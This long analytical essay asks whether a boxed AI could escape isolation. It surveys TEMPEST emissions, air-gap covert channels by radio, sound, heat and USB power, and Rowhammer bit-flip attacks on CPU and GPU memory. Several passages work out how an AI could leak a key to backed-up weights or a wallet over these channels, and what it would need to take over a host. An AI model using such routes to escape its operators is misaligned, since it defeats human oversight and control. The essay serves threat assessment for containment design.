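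Thompson's discriminator is harder to grade. Engineers knew that neighbouring components affect each other, which is one reason they have design rules. But if Thompson had shown the final 1,800 bits to a chip designer before testing them, the designer would have seen forbidden loops and cells with no connection to the output, and would have had no reason to expect the circuit to work. Someone who checked Layzell's oscillators by simulation would have rejected working designs. This looks like grade 4, where an observer can't recognise a solution even when shown it. The missing facts were more ordinary than those in the air conditioner case, though, because they were details of particular components rather than unknown laws of nature. A few seconds of testing on the bench would also have shown whether the circuit worked.

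The search had no concept of radio. Bird told Graham-Rowe that a single mutation had probably made the circuit sensitive to radio frequencies. So a system does not need to be more intelligent than its makers to find something they missed. Running many trials on real hardware and keeping whatever scores well may be enough. This supports Yudkowsky's remark that a less capable system can be hard to predict when it searches options that people handle badly.

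Blind search is seriously limited, however, by its need for a reward at each small step. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when the score depended only on whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, and Layzell had to reward noise to get his search started. Blind search would probably miss an escape route that gave no benefit until every part was in place. A system that could plan might find such a route, but these experiments included no such system, so they provide little evidence about how much planning would add.

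A fair objection to using these circuits as evidence about isolated systems is that the Sussex researchers wanted odd physics and removed the usual constraints to get it. Bird and colleagues say that the radio was possible only because they had relaxed many of those constraints, whereas someone building an isolated system keeps as many as possible. The experiments show what physical effects are available when nobody enforces the digital model, but they leave open how many of those effects a program could reach on a machine built to enforce it.

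The results were also often fragile. Layzell gave the discriminator's working range as plus or minus 5 °C, compared with about plus or minus 60 °C for most commercial chips. Thompson hoped to fix this by scoring each candidate on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages. An escape route that worked on only one chip and in a narrow temperature range would be hard to prepare in advance and use elsewhere. But fragility protects less if the system can keep searching on the machine it is trying to escape. When Thompson moved his circuit, continuing the search restored its performance in 100 generations.

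## Signals leaking across an air gap

The PCs in Layzell's laboratory unintentionally emitted radio signals. Cipher machines did the same during the Second World War, and governments studied the problem in secret for decades before a Dutch engineer demonstrated it on British television. More recently, researchers have written programs that make an isolated computer transmit data by radio, sound or heat.

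### A cipher machine that gave away its messages

The early history comes from *TEMPEST*, an article Jeffrey Friedman wrote for the US National Security Agency's journal in 1972, as Schneier noted in *The Discovery of TEMPEST* (2009). The title was the agency's cover name for the whole problem of leaking signals. The agency declassified the article on 29 April 2008, according to Interference Technology's *National Security Agency Declassifies Report on TEMPEST*.

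During World War II, the US Army and Navy encrypted teleprinter messages with Bell Telephone's 131-B2 mixer, which combined each message with a secret key tape. In 1943 a researcher at a Bell laboratory noticed by accident that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike every time one of these machines advanced a step. When he examined the spikes more closely, he found he could read the message the machine was encrypting.

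When Bell told the Army's Signal Corps, its officers doubted that such tiny signals mattered outside a laboratory and demanded proof. Bell put engineers in a building on Varick Street in New York, across the road and about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

Within about six months, Bell Labs had found three separate ways the signals escaped. It then built a modified mixer that contained them, but the casing trapped heat and made the machine hard to maintain and operate. The Signal Corps rejected it and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. Taken literally, this zone would not have covered the post where Bell itself had picked up the signals. After the war, the staff went home, the files were scattered or destroyed,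 and people apparently forgot the problem. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered it in the same model of mixer and reported reading text a quarter of a mile down the signal line.

This time government engineers tested every other cipher machine too, and according to NSA, "everything tested radiated". They also found a fourth kind of leak in machines with rotors. The power these machines drew varied with the number of rotors moving, so the voltage on the power line carried information. The fifth kind was sound. A microphone generally had to be in the same room because even a sheet of paper in the way could spoil the recording, but ordinary sound-proofing made eavesdropping easier by removing echoes. Censors cut most of the pages that follow in NSA's account but left the headings "Seismics" and "Flooding".

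Fixes came slowly. A teleprinter gave off five small spikes for each character, so engineers modified it to fire all its relays at once and produce a single spike. The size of that spike varied with the character, so analysts could still read the text quickly. Friedman admitted that people were finding leaks faster than they could stop them, and suggested that attacking might be more exciting than defending.

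Other governments may also have known about the effect. In 1954 the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, although teleprinters produced less interference. Friedman listed this among several signs that the Soviets were exploiting it.

### Van Eck's television set

Published work had mentioned the risk as early as 1967, but few people outside governments took it seriously until Wim van Eck, an engineer at the laboratories of the Dutch post and telephone company, tested ordinary computer screens. His 1985 paper, *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*, reported that he could read the screens from a distance with a normal television set. He wrote that defence specialists had known about such eavesdropping for more than twenty years. Everyone else had assumed that it required professionals with very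 sophisticated equipment.

The screens of the time drew a picture line by line, as televisions did, and amplified the picture signal to several hundred volts before it reached the tube. A little of this signal escaped as radio waves so similar to a television broadcast that a television could display them. They lacked only the timing information that holds a picture steady, which about $15 worth of electronics could supply.

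Van Eck got a clear picture at about 50 metres, or 10 metres if the screen had a metal case. He estimated that a better antenna and other improvements would extend this to about a kilometre, or 200 metres with a metal case. None of the screens he tested exceeded the limits then proposed for radio interference. Those limits were designed to protect other people's reception, so a screen could meet them and still reveal everything on it.

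In February 1985, Wim van Eck parked a van with a ten-metre mast in London and read screens inside buildings for the BBC programme *Tomorrow's World*. Many people watched in broad daylight, and nobody asked what he was doing. The Dutch radio authorities had also received complaints from people whose televisions were accidentally picking up information from a nearby travel agency.

### Radio from a computer's memory

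Nobody had tampered with the 131-B2 mixer or the travel agency's computer, so their emissions were side channels in the strict sense. If a program inside the machine produces emissions deliberately, they are a covert channel. Kuhn and Anderson discussed this for radio in 1998, as *BitWhisper* (Guri, 2015) acknowledges. Mordechai Guri, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, has since published a long series of papers on such channels with his colleagues.

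Two of them use the memory bus, the wires that carry data between the processor and memory. Rapid changes of current in the bus give off radio waves at frequencies related to the memory's clock speed. One common type of memory runs at about 2,400 MHz, which happens to fall in the band that Wi-Fi uses. A computer with no Wi-Fi hardware therefore emits faint radio waves in that band whenever a program moves a lot of data in or out of memory.

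Guri (2020), in *AIR-FI*, measured how far such a signal would carry at 100 bits per second. He used a software-defined radio, a receiver that software can tune to a wide range of frequencies. The signal from two unmodified workstations was usable to about two metres. The signal from another workstation, whose memory he had set to a speed in the Wi-Fi band, reached eight metres with almost no errors.

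The emphasis in the paper's abstract is on nearby phones and laptops as possible receivers, but an ordinary Wi-Fi adapter performed much worse than the special radio. It received only 1 to 16 bits per second, with 4% to 15% of the bits wrong at the highest rate.

Four years later, Guri (2024) improved on the speed in *RAMBO*, again using the memory bus and a software-defined radio. He received 100 bits per second without errors at seven metres from all three computers he tested. At 1,000 bits per second, the range fell to three metres and 2% to 4% of the bits were wrong. Speeds of 5,000 bits per second and more produced too many errors to be of much use.

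Both signals were almost unchanged when Guri ran the sending program in a virtual machine, an operating system confined by a hypervisor. The hypervisor controls which memory a program may read or write, but the data still travels along the same wires. Guri warned that heavy activity elsewhere on the computer might interrupt the signal.

### Sound without loudspeakers

Loudspeakers are the obvious way for a computer to send data by sound. *PowerHammer* (2018) mentions a 2013 experiment in which Hanspach used inaudible sound to send data between two laptops 19 metres apart, at 20 bits per second. By 2016 the recommended practice was to remove the loudspeakers from secure computers, which creates what specialists call an audio gap.

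*Fansmitter* (2016) presented a program that crossed the audio gap by changing the speed of the computer's cooling fans, and so their sound. A smartphone in the same room received the data. *PIXHELL Attack* (Guri, 2024) used a less obvious source of sound, the screen. A white pixel uses more power than a dark one, so a changing image changes the load on the display's electronics and makes its coils and capacitors vibrate. This faint noise carried data to a microphone two metres away, and the screen could look almost black during the transmission.

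Guri (2025), in *SmartAttack*, again used loudspeakers to send data, but received it with a smartwatch. A program on the isolated computer played sound at 18 kHz and above, too high for most people to hear, and the watch's microphone picked it up. Guri reported rates of up to 50 bits per second at more than six metres, but the measurements were erratic. At 50 bits per second from a laptop's own speakers, the watch lost all the data at eight metres but none at nine. He thought reflections might explain this. At 5 bits per second, the laptop's signal had no errors at any distance he tested.

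The watch's position also made a large difference, because the wearer's body absorbed part of the sound. The method relied on known physics, and its new element was a microphone that people wear all day and may forget to leave at the door.

### Heat, and a slow channel from 2026

A computer under heavy load warms the air around it, and a neighbouring computer can detect this with the temperature sensors that protect its own parts. BitWhisper sent data between two desktop PCs this way. When the machines stood side by side, the receiver's reading rose by one degree after about three minutes and by four degrees after 26. At 30 to 35 centimetres it rose by one degree at most, and beyond 40 centimetres it did not change. Guri gave the data rate as 1 to 8 bits per hour.

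The surroundings mattered as much as the distance. On a table in the middle of a room, with no wall to trap the warm air, the first degree of warming took about 25 minutes.

Unlike the other channels, BitWhisper works in both directions. Either PC can heat the other, so a signal can get into the isolated machine as well as out of it. In a demonstration, one computer sent a command by heat that made its neighbour aim and fire a toy rocket.

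The latest channel, described in *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, October 2026), is not much quicker. A program changes the power state of a USB port, and a phone left there to charge registers the changes as charging or not charging, at 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second. Somebody watching a USB mouse could read 1 bit per second from its visible behaviour. Unlike AIR-FI, the program needs administrator rights, and it may trigger notifications on the computer that reveal it. Some combinations of computer and phone did not work.

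The table lists the channels for which these papers give a rate. The last column shows the time to send a 4,096-bit encryption key, a common length for a long-lived secret, not counting error correction.

| Channel | What varies | Receiver | Distance | Rate | Time for the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guri's AIR-FI | Radio from the memory bus | Software-defined radio | About 2 m, or 8 m from one machine | 100 bit/s | 41 seconds |
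| Guri's AIR-FI | Radio from the memory bus | Wi-Fi adapter | About 1 to 8 m | 1–16 bit/s | 4 to 68 minutes |
| Guri's RAMBO | Radio from the memory bus | Software-defined radio | 3 m at the highest rate, 7 m at the lowest | 100–1,000 bit/s | 4 to 41 seconds |
| Guri's SmartAttack | Ultrasound from loudspeakers | Smartwatch | Over 6 m | Up to 50 bit/s | 82 seconds or more |
| Choi and colleagues' SPECTER | Power state of a USB port | Phone or observer | At the port, or in sight of it | 0.2–1 bit/s | 1.1 to 5.7 hours |
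| Guri's BitWhisper | Heat from the processor | Sensors in a neighbouring PC | Up to 40 cm | 1–8 bits per hour | 21 to 171 days |

### How much has to get out

How alarming these rates are depends on how much data somebody wants to send. At 100 bits per second, the 4,096-bit key takes 4,096 ÷ 100 = 40.96 seconds. (The RAMBO paper gives 41.96, apparently a slip.) A terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, takes 8 × 10¹⁰ seconds at the same rate, which is about 2,500 years. At RAMBO's highest rate, it would still take about 250 years.

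AIR-FI would therefore be too slow for an AI to copy itself out of the building. At 100 bits per second, extracting the 70-billion-parameter model in MIRI's example would take more than 150 years.

But an AI might have reasons to send much less. At 100 bits per second, a page of 2,000 characters, or about 16,000 bits, takes under three minutes to send. In a full day, the AI could send about a megabyte, enough for the plain text of a long novel or a fair-sized computer program. If an encrypted copy of the model's weights is already on an outside server, perhaps as a backup, the AI only has to send the key.

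Even heat might be fast enough to leak the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Such a key is only 256 bits long, so BitWhisper, which sends data by heat, would take 32 hours at its highest rate or about eleven days at its lowest. *BeatCoin* (2018), which examined ways to steal these keys, considered BitWhisper less relevant because it was so slow. But a program that has the machine to itself for months can wait longer than a thief who might be caught.

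Lampson proposed tolerating some leakage and capping its rate, but how well a cap protects a secret depends on the secret's size. A cap of a few bits per second protects a large model very well but hardly protects a password.

### Code inside and a receiver nearby

The usual objection to the laboratory results is that they assume the hardest part is done, with malicious software already on the isolated computer and a receiver already within a few metres. Choi and colleagues say that the original break-in is outside the scope of their paper. SmartAttack requires infecting both the computer and the watch of somebody who can get near it. Somebody who can bring software in on a USB drive can often take data out the same way, and Guri reports in the PIXHELL paper that this is how publicly documented intruders have done it.

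The first half of this objection doesn't apply to the older cases, because the cipher machines and screens leaked while doing their normal work and an attacker only had to listen. But *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* found few published cases in which an attacker gained anything in practice from such emissions. It says the commonly quoted example is from the First World War, when armies listened to enemy field telephones that used the ground as a return wire. The shortage of published cases is weak evidence about how often such eavesdropping succeeds, since successful spies seldom publish.

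The argument about a boxed AI assumes that the first condition is already met, since the unwanted program is the AI itself. But the AI may have less control over the hardware than Guri's programs had. Other people's software schedules the calculations of a language model that only reads and writes text, so the model has little control over when the memory is busy. If its makers let it write and run programs, however, it may have all the control it needs. AIR-FI required no special privileges and worked from a virtual machine, while SPECTER required administrator rights, which a careful operator would not give the AI.

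The second condition remains, because even an intelligent system inside the air gap needs a receiver outside it. Receivers are sometimes there by chance, as the televisions near the travel agency were, but those worked because the screen's signal resembled a television broadcast. The Wi-Fi adapter in Guri's experiment measured the energy at different frequencies rather than receiving Wi-Fi messages, and his software worked out the bits from those measurements. A phone without that software would have registered only some interference. Guri also wrote both the sender and the receiver to suit each other.

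An AI with no accomplice would have to send a signal without knowing whether anyone was receiving it, and most of these channels could not carry a reply. A spy who wanted the model and had equipment ready outside could help it. The AI could also persuade an employee to leave a suitable phone beside the machine, but the radio signal would then matter little, because the AI would already have escaped through the permitted channel.

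The experiments therefore only partly support the boxed AI argument. They show that a computer with no network connection can send readable data several metres, but not that a program can do so alone, because in every experiment a person had set up the receiver.

### How surprising the leaks were

Bell's discovery in 1943 was the biggest surprise in this history. The researcher made it by accident, after Bell had assured the military that the machine was secure. But physicists had known since the nineteenth century that changing currents give off radio waves, and armies had already eavesdropped on leaking telephone currents. The discovery was at most grade 3 on the four-grade scale, something that nobody involved had conceived but that anyone could grasp once told. The Signal Corps officers' doubts don't make it grade 4, because they understood the physics and only needed a demonstration.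 They didn't believe the effect would work in the field until an hour's recording and a few hours' analysis convinced them.

The 1951 rediscovery was a grade 2 surprise, in which specialists knew something the designer did not, except that these specialists had left and their files were gone. An organisation can lose the ability to foresee a problem as well as gain it. Van Eck's readers also had a grade 2 surprise, but theirs was more excusable because the governments that knew how to prevent the leak kept the methods and test standards secret.

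The laboratory channels are mostly grade 1, new instances of a known principle. BitWhisper's abstract says that people had assumed two neighbouring computers could not exchange data across an air gap, but the paper credits Murdoch with suggesting heat as a covert channel in 2006, nine years earlier. The NSA had identified sound as a way for machines to leak information by the mid-1950s. People who removed loudspeakers sixty years later had evidently accepted the general idea, but they overlooked the noise from the fans.

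These cases do not support the claim that an AI would find escape routes its makers could not recognise. A radio engineer in 1943 could have understood RAMBO without much trouble once someone had explained what a memory chip was.

These examples show that knowing a general principle may help little with particular cases. Friedman warned in his article that switches, relays "and other components" in any machine that processes information electrically may emit radio or sound. His wording covers a memory bus designed decades later, but readers couldn't have learned from it that one kind of memory would run at the frequency of Wi-Fi, or that employees would wear microphones on their wrists. Some of the later surprises came from changes in the equipment, so even a list of leaks that was complete at the time would have gone out of date.

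A rule from the 1950s was vague enough to cover unknown components and still definite enough to follow. After the rediscovery, the new policy required stations to control 200 feet in every direction around a cipher centre, unless they could mask the signals or obtain a waiver. NSA admits that the figure was arbitrary. It was the largest zone that most stations could reasonably maintain. Even so, nobody would have had to think of memory chips for the zone to keep every receiver in the table out of range. The one exception is the watch, which an employee allowed inside the zone could have worn in.

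## Rowhammer and faults beneath the digital model

Rowhammer lets a program change another program's data just by reading its own. It does this by making the computer work incorrectly, whereas the computers in the air-gap experiments worked correctly while they leaked data.

### How a memory cell loses its bit

A computer's main memory consists of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips. Each cell has a capacitor, which holds a small electric charge, and a transistor that acts as its switch. A charged capacitor represents one value of a bit and an empty capacitor the other. The cells form a grid, and all the cells in a row share a control wire called the wordline. Kim, Daly and colleagues, in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, the 2014 paper that made the problem widely known, describe what happens when a processor uses a row:

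1. The memory controller raises the voltage on the wordline, which opens the row. The switches turn on, and the charge in the cells flows out to a set of amplifiers called the row buffer. This destroys the data in the cells, but the buffer immediately writes it back.
2. The processor reads or changes the data in the buffer.
3. The controller lowers the voltage again, which closes the row. It has to do this before it can open another row in the same section of the chip.

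Charge also leaks out of a cell when nothing is using it. The standard for DDR3, a type of memory in common use at the time, guarantees that a cell will keep its bit for at least 64 milliseconds, so the controller must restore, or refresh, every row at least that often. Electrically, refreshing a row is the same as opening it.

Each time a row opens and closes, the changing voltage on its wordline slightly disturbs the rows on either side, and some of their cells lose charge faster than usual. A single opening does no harm, but if a program makes the controller open the same row often enough between two refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose so much charge that its bit changes. The next refresh then restores the wrong value.

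Kim and colleagues were not certain how the disturbance travels. The wordline might briefly turn on some switches in the next row, current might flow through unintended bridges between wires, or energetic electrons might end up in neighbouring cells. At least one big manufacturer confirmed all three were possible. Shrinking the cells makes the problem worse because they hold less charge and sit closer together.

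In tests by Kim and colleagues, the most fragile cells flipped after 139,000 openings of a nearby row. At one opening every 55 nanoseconds, this takes about 7.6 milliseconds, well within the normal 64 milliseconds between refreshes. The errors disappeared when the researchers refreshed the memory every 8 milliseconds, which leaves time for only slightly more than 139,000 openings. They also disappeared when the openings were more than 500 nanoseconds apart, since fewer than 128,000 then fit into 64 milliseconds.

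### 110 modules out of 129

Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules, the small circuit boards that carry the chips, from three major manufacturers and found errors in 110 of them. The oldest modules dated from 2008, but the earliest with errors was from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 had errors. In the worst case, one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable, and a single two-gigabyte module could produce about ten million errors.

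Chips from all three manufacturers began to fail at about the same time. In *RowHammer*, a short summary of the study, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) attribute this to the growing difficulty of making cells smaller. They also explain why factory testing missed so many faulty chips. A test that caught every such error could take days or weeks, because each row has to be opened a huge number of times. Looking for unusually leaky cells would not have helped either, since these were almost never the cells that flipped.

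The errors were not random. When the researchers repeated a test ten times, more than 70% of the cells that failed did so every time.

These measurements came from a special test board, so Kim and colleagues also tried ordinary processors with a short program that needed no special privileges. Over two runs, it flipped about 16,000 to 23,000 bits on each of three Intel processors. It flipped 59 on an AMD processor, which accessed memory about half as fast. A control program that kept reading from a single row, which could therefore stay open, flipped none, which showed that the errors came from opening and closing the row rather than from reading it.

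Reading from memory should not change any data, and writing should change only the location written to, but Rowhammer violates both rules. Kim and colleagues thought someone could use it to crash a computer or perhaps take it over, but they left that research to others.

### From a memory error to a broken boundary

Seaborn and Dullien used flipped bits to break two boundaries. They described the attacks in *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (2015), a post for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws.

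Rowhammer could be used to escape the sandbox of Native Client, Google's system for running untrusted machine code safely. Native Client inspected each program before running it and accepted only instructions it considered safe. A flipped bit could make safe code unsafe after the inspection. Seaborn, who worked on Native Client, wrote that its safety depended on the assumption that memory locations don't change unless something writes to them. A mathematical proof that the inspection was correct would have depended on the same assumption.

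The other boundary was between an ordinary program and the kernel, the core of the operating system, which decides what memory each program may use. On a vulnerable machine running Linux, their program gained access to all physical memory. They tested it on a machine doing little else, and thought a busy one might take more work.

Seaborn and Dullien tested 29 laptops for bit flips and found them in 15. They tested whatever laptops were available, and 16 of the 29 were the same model, so the result doesn't show that half of all laptops were vulnerable. They also warned that a laptop without flips in their test might still be vulnerable. They found no flips in the desktop machines they tested, but all of those had error-correcting memory, which could have hidden the flips.

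Google responded by making Native Client reject the processor instruction that the sandbox program had used. Seaborn and Dullien noted that ordinary memory accesses might also work, in which case a web page might be able to flip bits. Kim and colleagues report that other researchers soon did this with JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Blocking the instruction had removed one way to disturb the memory without making the memory itself any less fragile.

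### Twelve years of fixes

Manufacturers couldn't replace all the memory already in use, so almost all of them made computers refresh it more often. In *Retrospective* (2023), Mutlu, who co-wrote the 2014 study, calls this the only practical measure for existing machines, though it slows them down and uses more energy. The faster refresh was only partly effective. Seaborn and Dullien could flip a bit on one laptop in less than five minutes. After they installed the manufacturer's latest update, which they suspected had raised the refresh rate, it took almost 40 minutes. Some modules in the 2014 study still had errors at twice the normal refresh rate.

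Kim and colleagues had proposed a cheaper solution. Whenever a row closes, the controller also refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability. If this probability is 0.001, a given neighbour has a 0.0005 chance of a refresh each time. Its chance of being missed 139,000 times in a row is

0.9995^139,000 ≈ 6 × 10⁻³¹

The average slowdown was only 0.2%. Intel put a similar scheme into its memory controllers.

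But the calculation depends on how many openings a cell can withstand, and that number fell as cells got smaller. By 2023, bits in the most advanced chips could flip after about 10,000 openings, according to Mutlu. With the same setting, the chance of missing a neighbour is then 0.9995^10,000, or about one in 150. A program can try many times a second, so the original setting is no longer safe. The method still works if the controller uses a higher probability, but this means more refreshes and lower speed.

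Memory manufacturers built another defence, targeted row refresh, into DDR4, the next generation. The chip itself detects rows that are opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours. In 2020 Mutlu and other researchers showed that these chips were still vulnerable to Rowhammer, although manufacturers had said they were free of it. The chip could track only a limited number of rows, so activity spread over many rows could keep it from detecting the ones doing the damage. In a later study, his group bypassed the protection in every chip it tested.

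Error-correcting memory, or ECC, stores extra bits to repair errors. The usual kind can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. With three or more, it can "correct" the data to a wrong value without any warning. In 2014, Kim and colleagues found as many as four errors in one small block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists later attacks that defeated error correction in DDR3 and DDR4, and others on DDR5, whose chips have error correction built in.

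A newer defence, refresh management, gives cells extra time to recover when a row has been very active. The DDR5 standard includes it, but studies cited in Sims's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* suggest that processors don't use it yet. Protection can also still reduce performance. On 29 October 2026, Antipov reported in the Russian news article *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* that AMD had slowed down DDR5 memory to guard against Rowhammer and that ordinary users had noticed the effects.

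### Graphics memory, 2025 and 2026

For a decade, nearly all of this research was about a computer processor's main memory. Graphics cards, which also run AI models, have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (2025), by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto, was the first study to flip bits in the memory of an NVIDIA card. The researchers found eight flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. These flips were enough to make an AI model less accurate. They found none on a laptop's RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card that uses a different type of memory, HBM. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction.

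In April 2026 three groups went further and used bit flips on a graphics card to take over the computer it was in. Their attacks are called GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. The first two work only if the computer's IOMMU is off, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach, and many computers leave it off by default. GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. Cards varied widely in how easily their bits flipped. GeForge produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 but only 202 on an A6000. The GDDRHammer team examined 25 GDDR6 cards, according to the French news report *GDDRHammer et GeForge*.

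Unlike these attacks, GPUThor, which the Toronto group published in August 2026, worked with error correction on. Earlier attacks had produced between 16 and 758 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues got about 114,000 on that card and up to 377,000 on the most vulnerable of the four GPU models they tested. This is comparable to the 550,000 that other researchers had found in DDR4 memory. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block, where error correction can't repair them.

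The researchers could turn on error correction only for the A6000, because they had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't offer the option. The A6000 then had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made the card unusable until somebody reset it. The researchers also found two ways to take over the host computer. One used a triple error that the card "corrected" to a wrong value, and it worked even with the IOMMU on. The other used a double error and worked only with the IOMMU off. The card detected the double error but took about ten milliseconds to shut down, which was long enough for the program to gain control. Finding usable errors took four days, and the takeover took less than two minutes.

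With error correction on, the Toronto group demonstrated the takeover only on the A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly reported that it worked on all four models.

| Attack | Date | Cards | Result | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | A6000 | Less accurate AI model | Error correction off |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | A6000 | Takeover of the host | Error correction off, IOMMU off |
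| GeForge | April 2026 | RTX 3060, A6000 | Takeover of the host | Error correction off, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | A6000 | Takeover of the host | Error correction off, IOMMU on or off |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte | Error correction off |
| GPUThor, double errors | August 2026 | A6000 | Takeover of the host | Error correction on, IOMMU off |
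| GPUThor, triple error | August 2026 | A6000 | Takeover of the host | Error correction on, IOMMU on or off |

NVIDIA no longer considers error correction sufficient protection against Rowhammer. OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers, passed on NVIDIA's new advice to use error correction and the IOMMU together and to watch for unusual memory errors. A software update can't fully solve the problem because the weakness is in the memory hardware.

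Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the cards they tested that used HBM, the GDDR6X variant, or newer GDDR6. Data-centre cards such as the A100 use HBM, so these results don't show that the cards in large AI data centres are vulnerable. But people had also thought GDDR6 was safe with error correction on, until someone found a more intensive access pattern.

### Who was surprised

Memory manufacturers already knew that cells can disturb each other. Kim and colleagues trace this knowledge back to the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip. Manufacturers had been improving the isolation between cells ever since and tested finished chips for disturbance errors. By 2012 Intel had filed several patent applications about "row hammer", the earliest of which became public while the 2014 paper was under review.

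Mutlu writes that his group stumbled on the problem, but they were already studying what goes wrong as memory cells shrink. They knew that reading flash memory, the kind in USB drives, can disturb nearby cells, and they wanted to know how common this was in DRAM. Not everyone found the answer important. One conference rejected their paper in 2013, and two of the six reviewers at the next one voted against it.

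Security researchers knew before Rowhammer that a wrong bit could be dangerous. *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel, 2003) described, as Seaborn and Dullien explain, how a program could use random memory errors to escape from a Java virtual machine, software meant to confine the programs it runs. The program could not choose where an error would fall. With Rowhammer, a program can cause the errors itself, and because the same cells tend to flip each time, it can find out in advance which flips will be useful.

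By 2012, memory engineers knew that heavy use of one row could corrupt another, and security researchers had known since 2003 that corrupted memory could defeat a sandbox. The new step was to combine the two facts. Apart from the 2014 paper, Seaborn and Dullien had seen no public material on Rowhammer that discussed security. They suspected that manufacturers had thought of it only as a reliability problem. Someone may have made the connection earlier and kept quiet, but there is no public evidence of that.

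For sandbox designers, this was a grade 2 surprise, because specialists knew about it and the designers did not. Making the connection was at most grade 3, since anyone who knew both facts could understand it immediately. The designers needed to talk to memory engineers, and to ask what an attacker could do with a fault that the engineers considered rare and accidental. Better physics would not have helped them much.

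In August 2026, researchers from the universities of Birmingham and Durham reported a similar oversight. Software could rewrite a small configuration chip on some memory modules, making a computer register more memory than it had. The extra addresses mapped to memory already in use, which let a program bypass some of the strongest isolation in Windows 11. The attack requires privileged access. In Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026), the study's lead author, Sam Collins, says that misconfigured memory "was originally a reliability issue". Vendors had not checked for this problem despite twelve years of work on Rowhammer.

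### The "trump card" objection

In a 2022 online debate about AI risk, an engineer who had spent a career on hardware and software systems objected to people citing Rowhammer as if the existence of such attacks proved that secure systems were impossible. He thought the details showed otherwise.

His main point was that the attack has many preconditions. The attacker has to know the hardware, the software, and which bit to flip. The target must run the attacker's code and give it minutes or even days of uninterrupted time. It must not check and repair its memory too quickly, and it must not crash when the wrong bits flip. If three separate computers compare their results, two can outvote one with an error. A simple controller that runs only a fixed program from read-only memory never runs the attacker's code.

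He also pointed out that eight years after the discovery, researchers had published dozens of successful attacks, but nobody knew of one outside a laboratory. Real intruders were still using methods such as leaving infected USB drives for people to find.

There still seem to be no known Rowhammer attacks in the wild. Sims, writing about the April 2026 results, says that nobody has reported one, and Antipov wrote in late October that there had been no real incidents. An attack could have gone unnoticed, since a crash caused by flipped bits looks much like any other hardware fault. But if criminals had used Rowhammer on a large scale for twelve years, somebody would probably have caught them. This could change after the Toronto group releases its code, which The Next Web said would happen on 15 November 2026.

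Only some of the preconditions still hold. Error correction no longer rules out a takeover, at least on the A6000, and the double-error method gains control before the card shuts down. The attacker still needs days of preparation, and OSG confirms the most important condition, that the attacker must be able to run specially written code on the card.

People who cite Rowhammer can reply that an attack can disprove a security claim even if no criminal has ever used it. If a designer claims that a confined program can't change memory outside its sandbox, the program only has to flip one bit out there to prove the claim false. Testing a machine doesn't restore the claim because, as Seaborn and Dullien put it, a test can show that a machine is vulnerable but not that it is invulnerable.

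The lack of real attacks is also weaker evidence about a boxed AI than about criminals, who usually have easier options. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes that an attacker has simpler ways to run code on a home computer than through the graphics card. If the makers of a box have blocked all the easy ways out, a program inside has more reason to try a hard one. Most other systems are protected because an attacker must first get code running on them, but an AI that can write and run its own programs may already meet that condition.

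But the reply only rebuts the claim that escape is impossible, and leaves open how likely it is. Fourteen of Seaborn and Dullien's laptops had no flips, and a takeover on an A6000 doesn't show that the same attack would work on an A100. A boxed AI would need susceptible memory, enough control over how the machine used it, and several days without anyone becoming suspicious of the errors. If it succeeded, it would control one computer, and it would still have to cross the air gap if there was one.

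The engineer was therefore right that Rowhammer doesn't make security hopeless. An attack on one machine doesn't refute a reasoned argument that a different machine is safe enough. But the engineer's best remedy is to refuse to run code from anyone untrusted, and people who build a box to run an untrusted AI's code can't do that.

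## Whether past surprises show that more remain

Cipher machines, computer screens and memory chips all surprised the people responsible for them. Anyone who reasons from those surprises to an isolated system that somebody builds today relies on some version of four premises:

1. Competent defenders have repeatedly run into routes that were not on their lists.
2. The next isolated system resembles the earlier ones closely enough for this to happen again.
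3. A more capable searcher would find more routes than people have found.
4. Some of the routes that remain are usable, and using them would matter.

Premises 1 and 2 would be enough to conclude that present lists are probably incomplete. The conclusion that a boxed AI might well get out also requires premises 3 and 4, which have much less direct evidence.

### The barriers that held

A sealed room that stays sealed for thirty years gives nobody anything to publish, so the famous cases give a count of failures but not of the systems they came from. Ten failures could come from 20 systems, half of which failed, or from 10,000 systems, of which one in a thousand did. Someone building a new system can't learn the failure rate from these cases.

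Published experiments are also a selected sample. A researcher who tries to send data by some unpromising effect and receives only noise will probably try another effect without writing a paper about the first. The published channels are the ones that worked, out of an unknown number of attempts.

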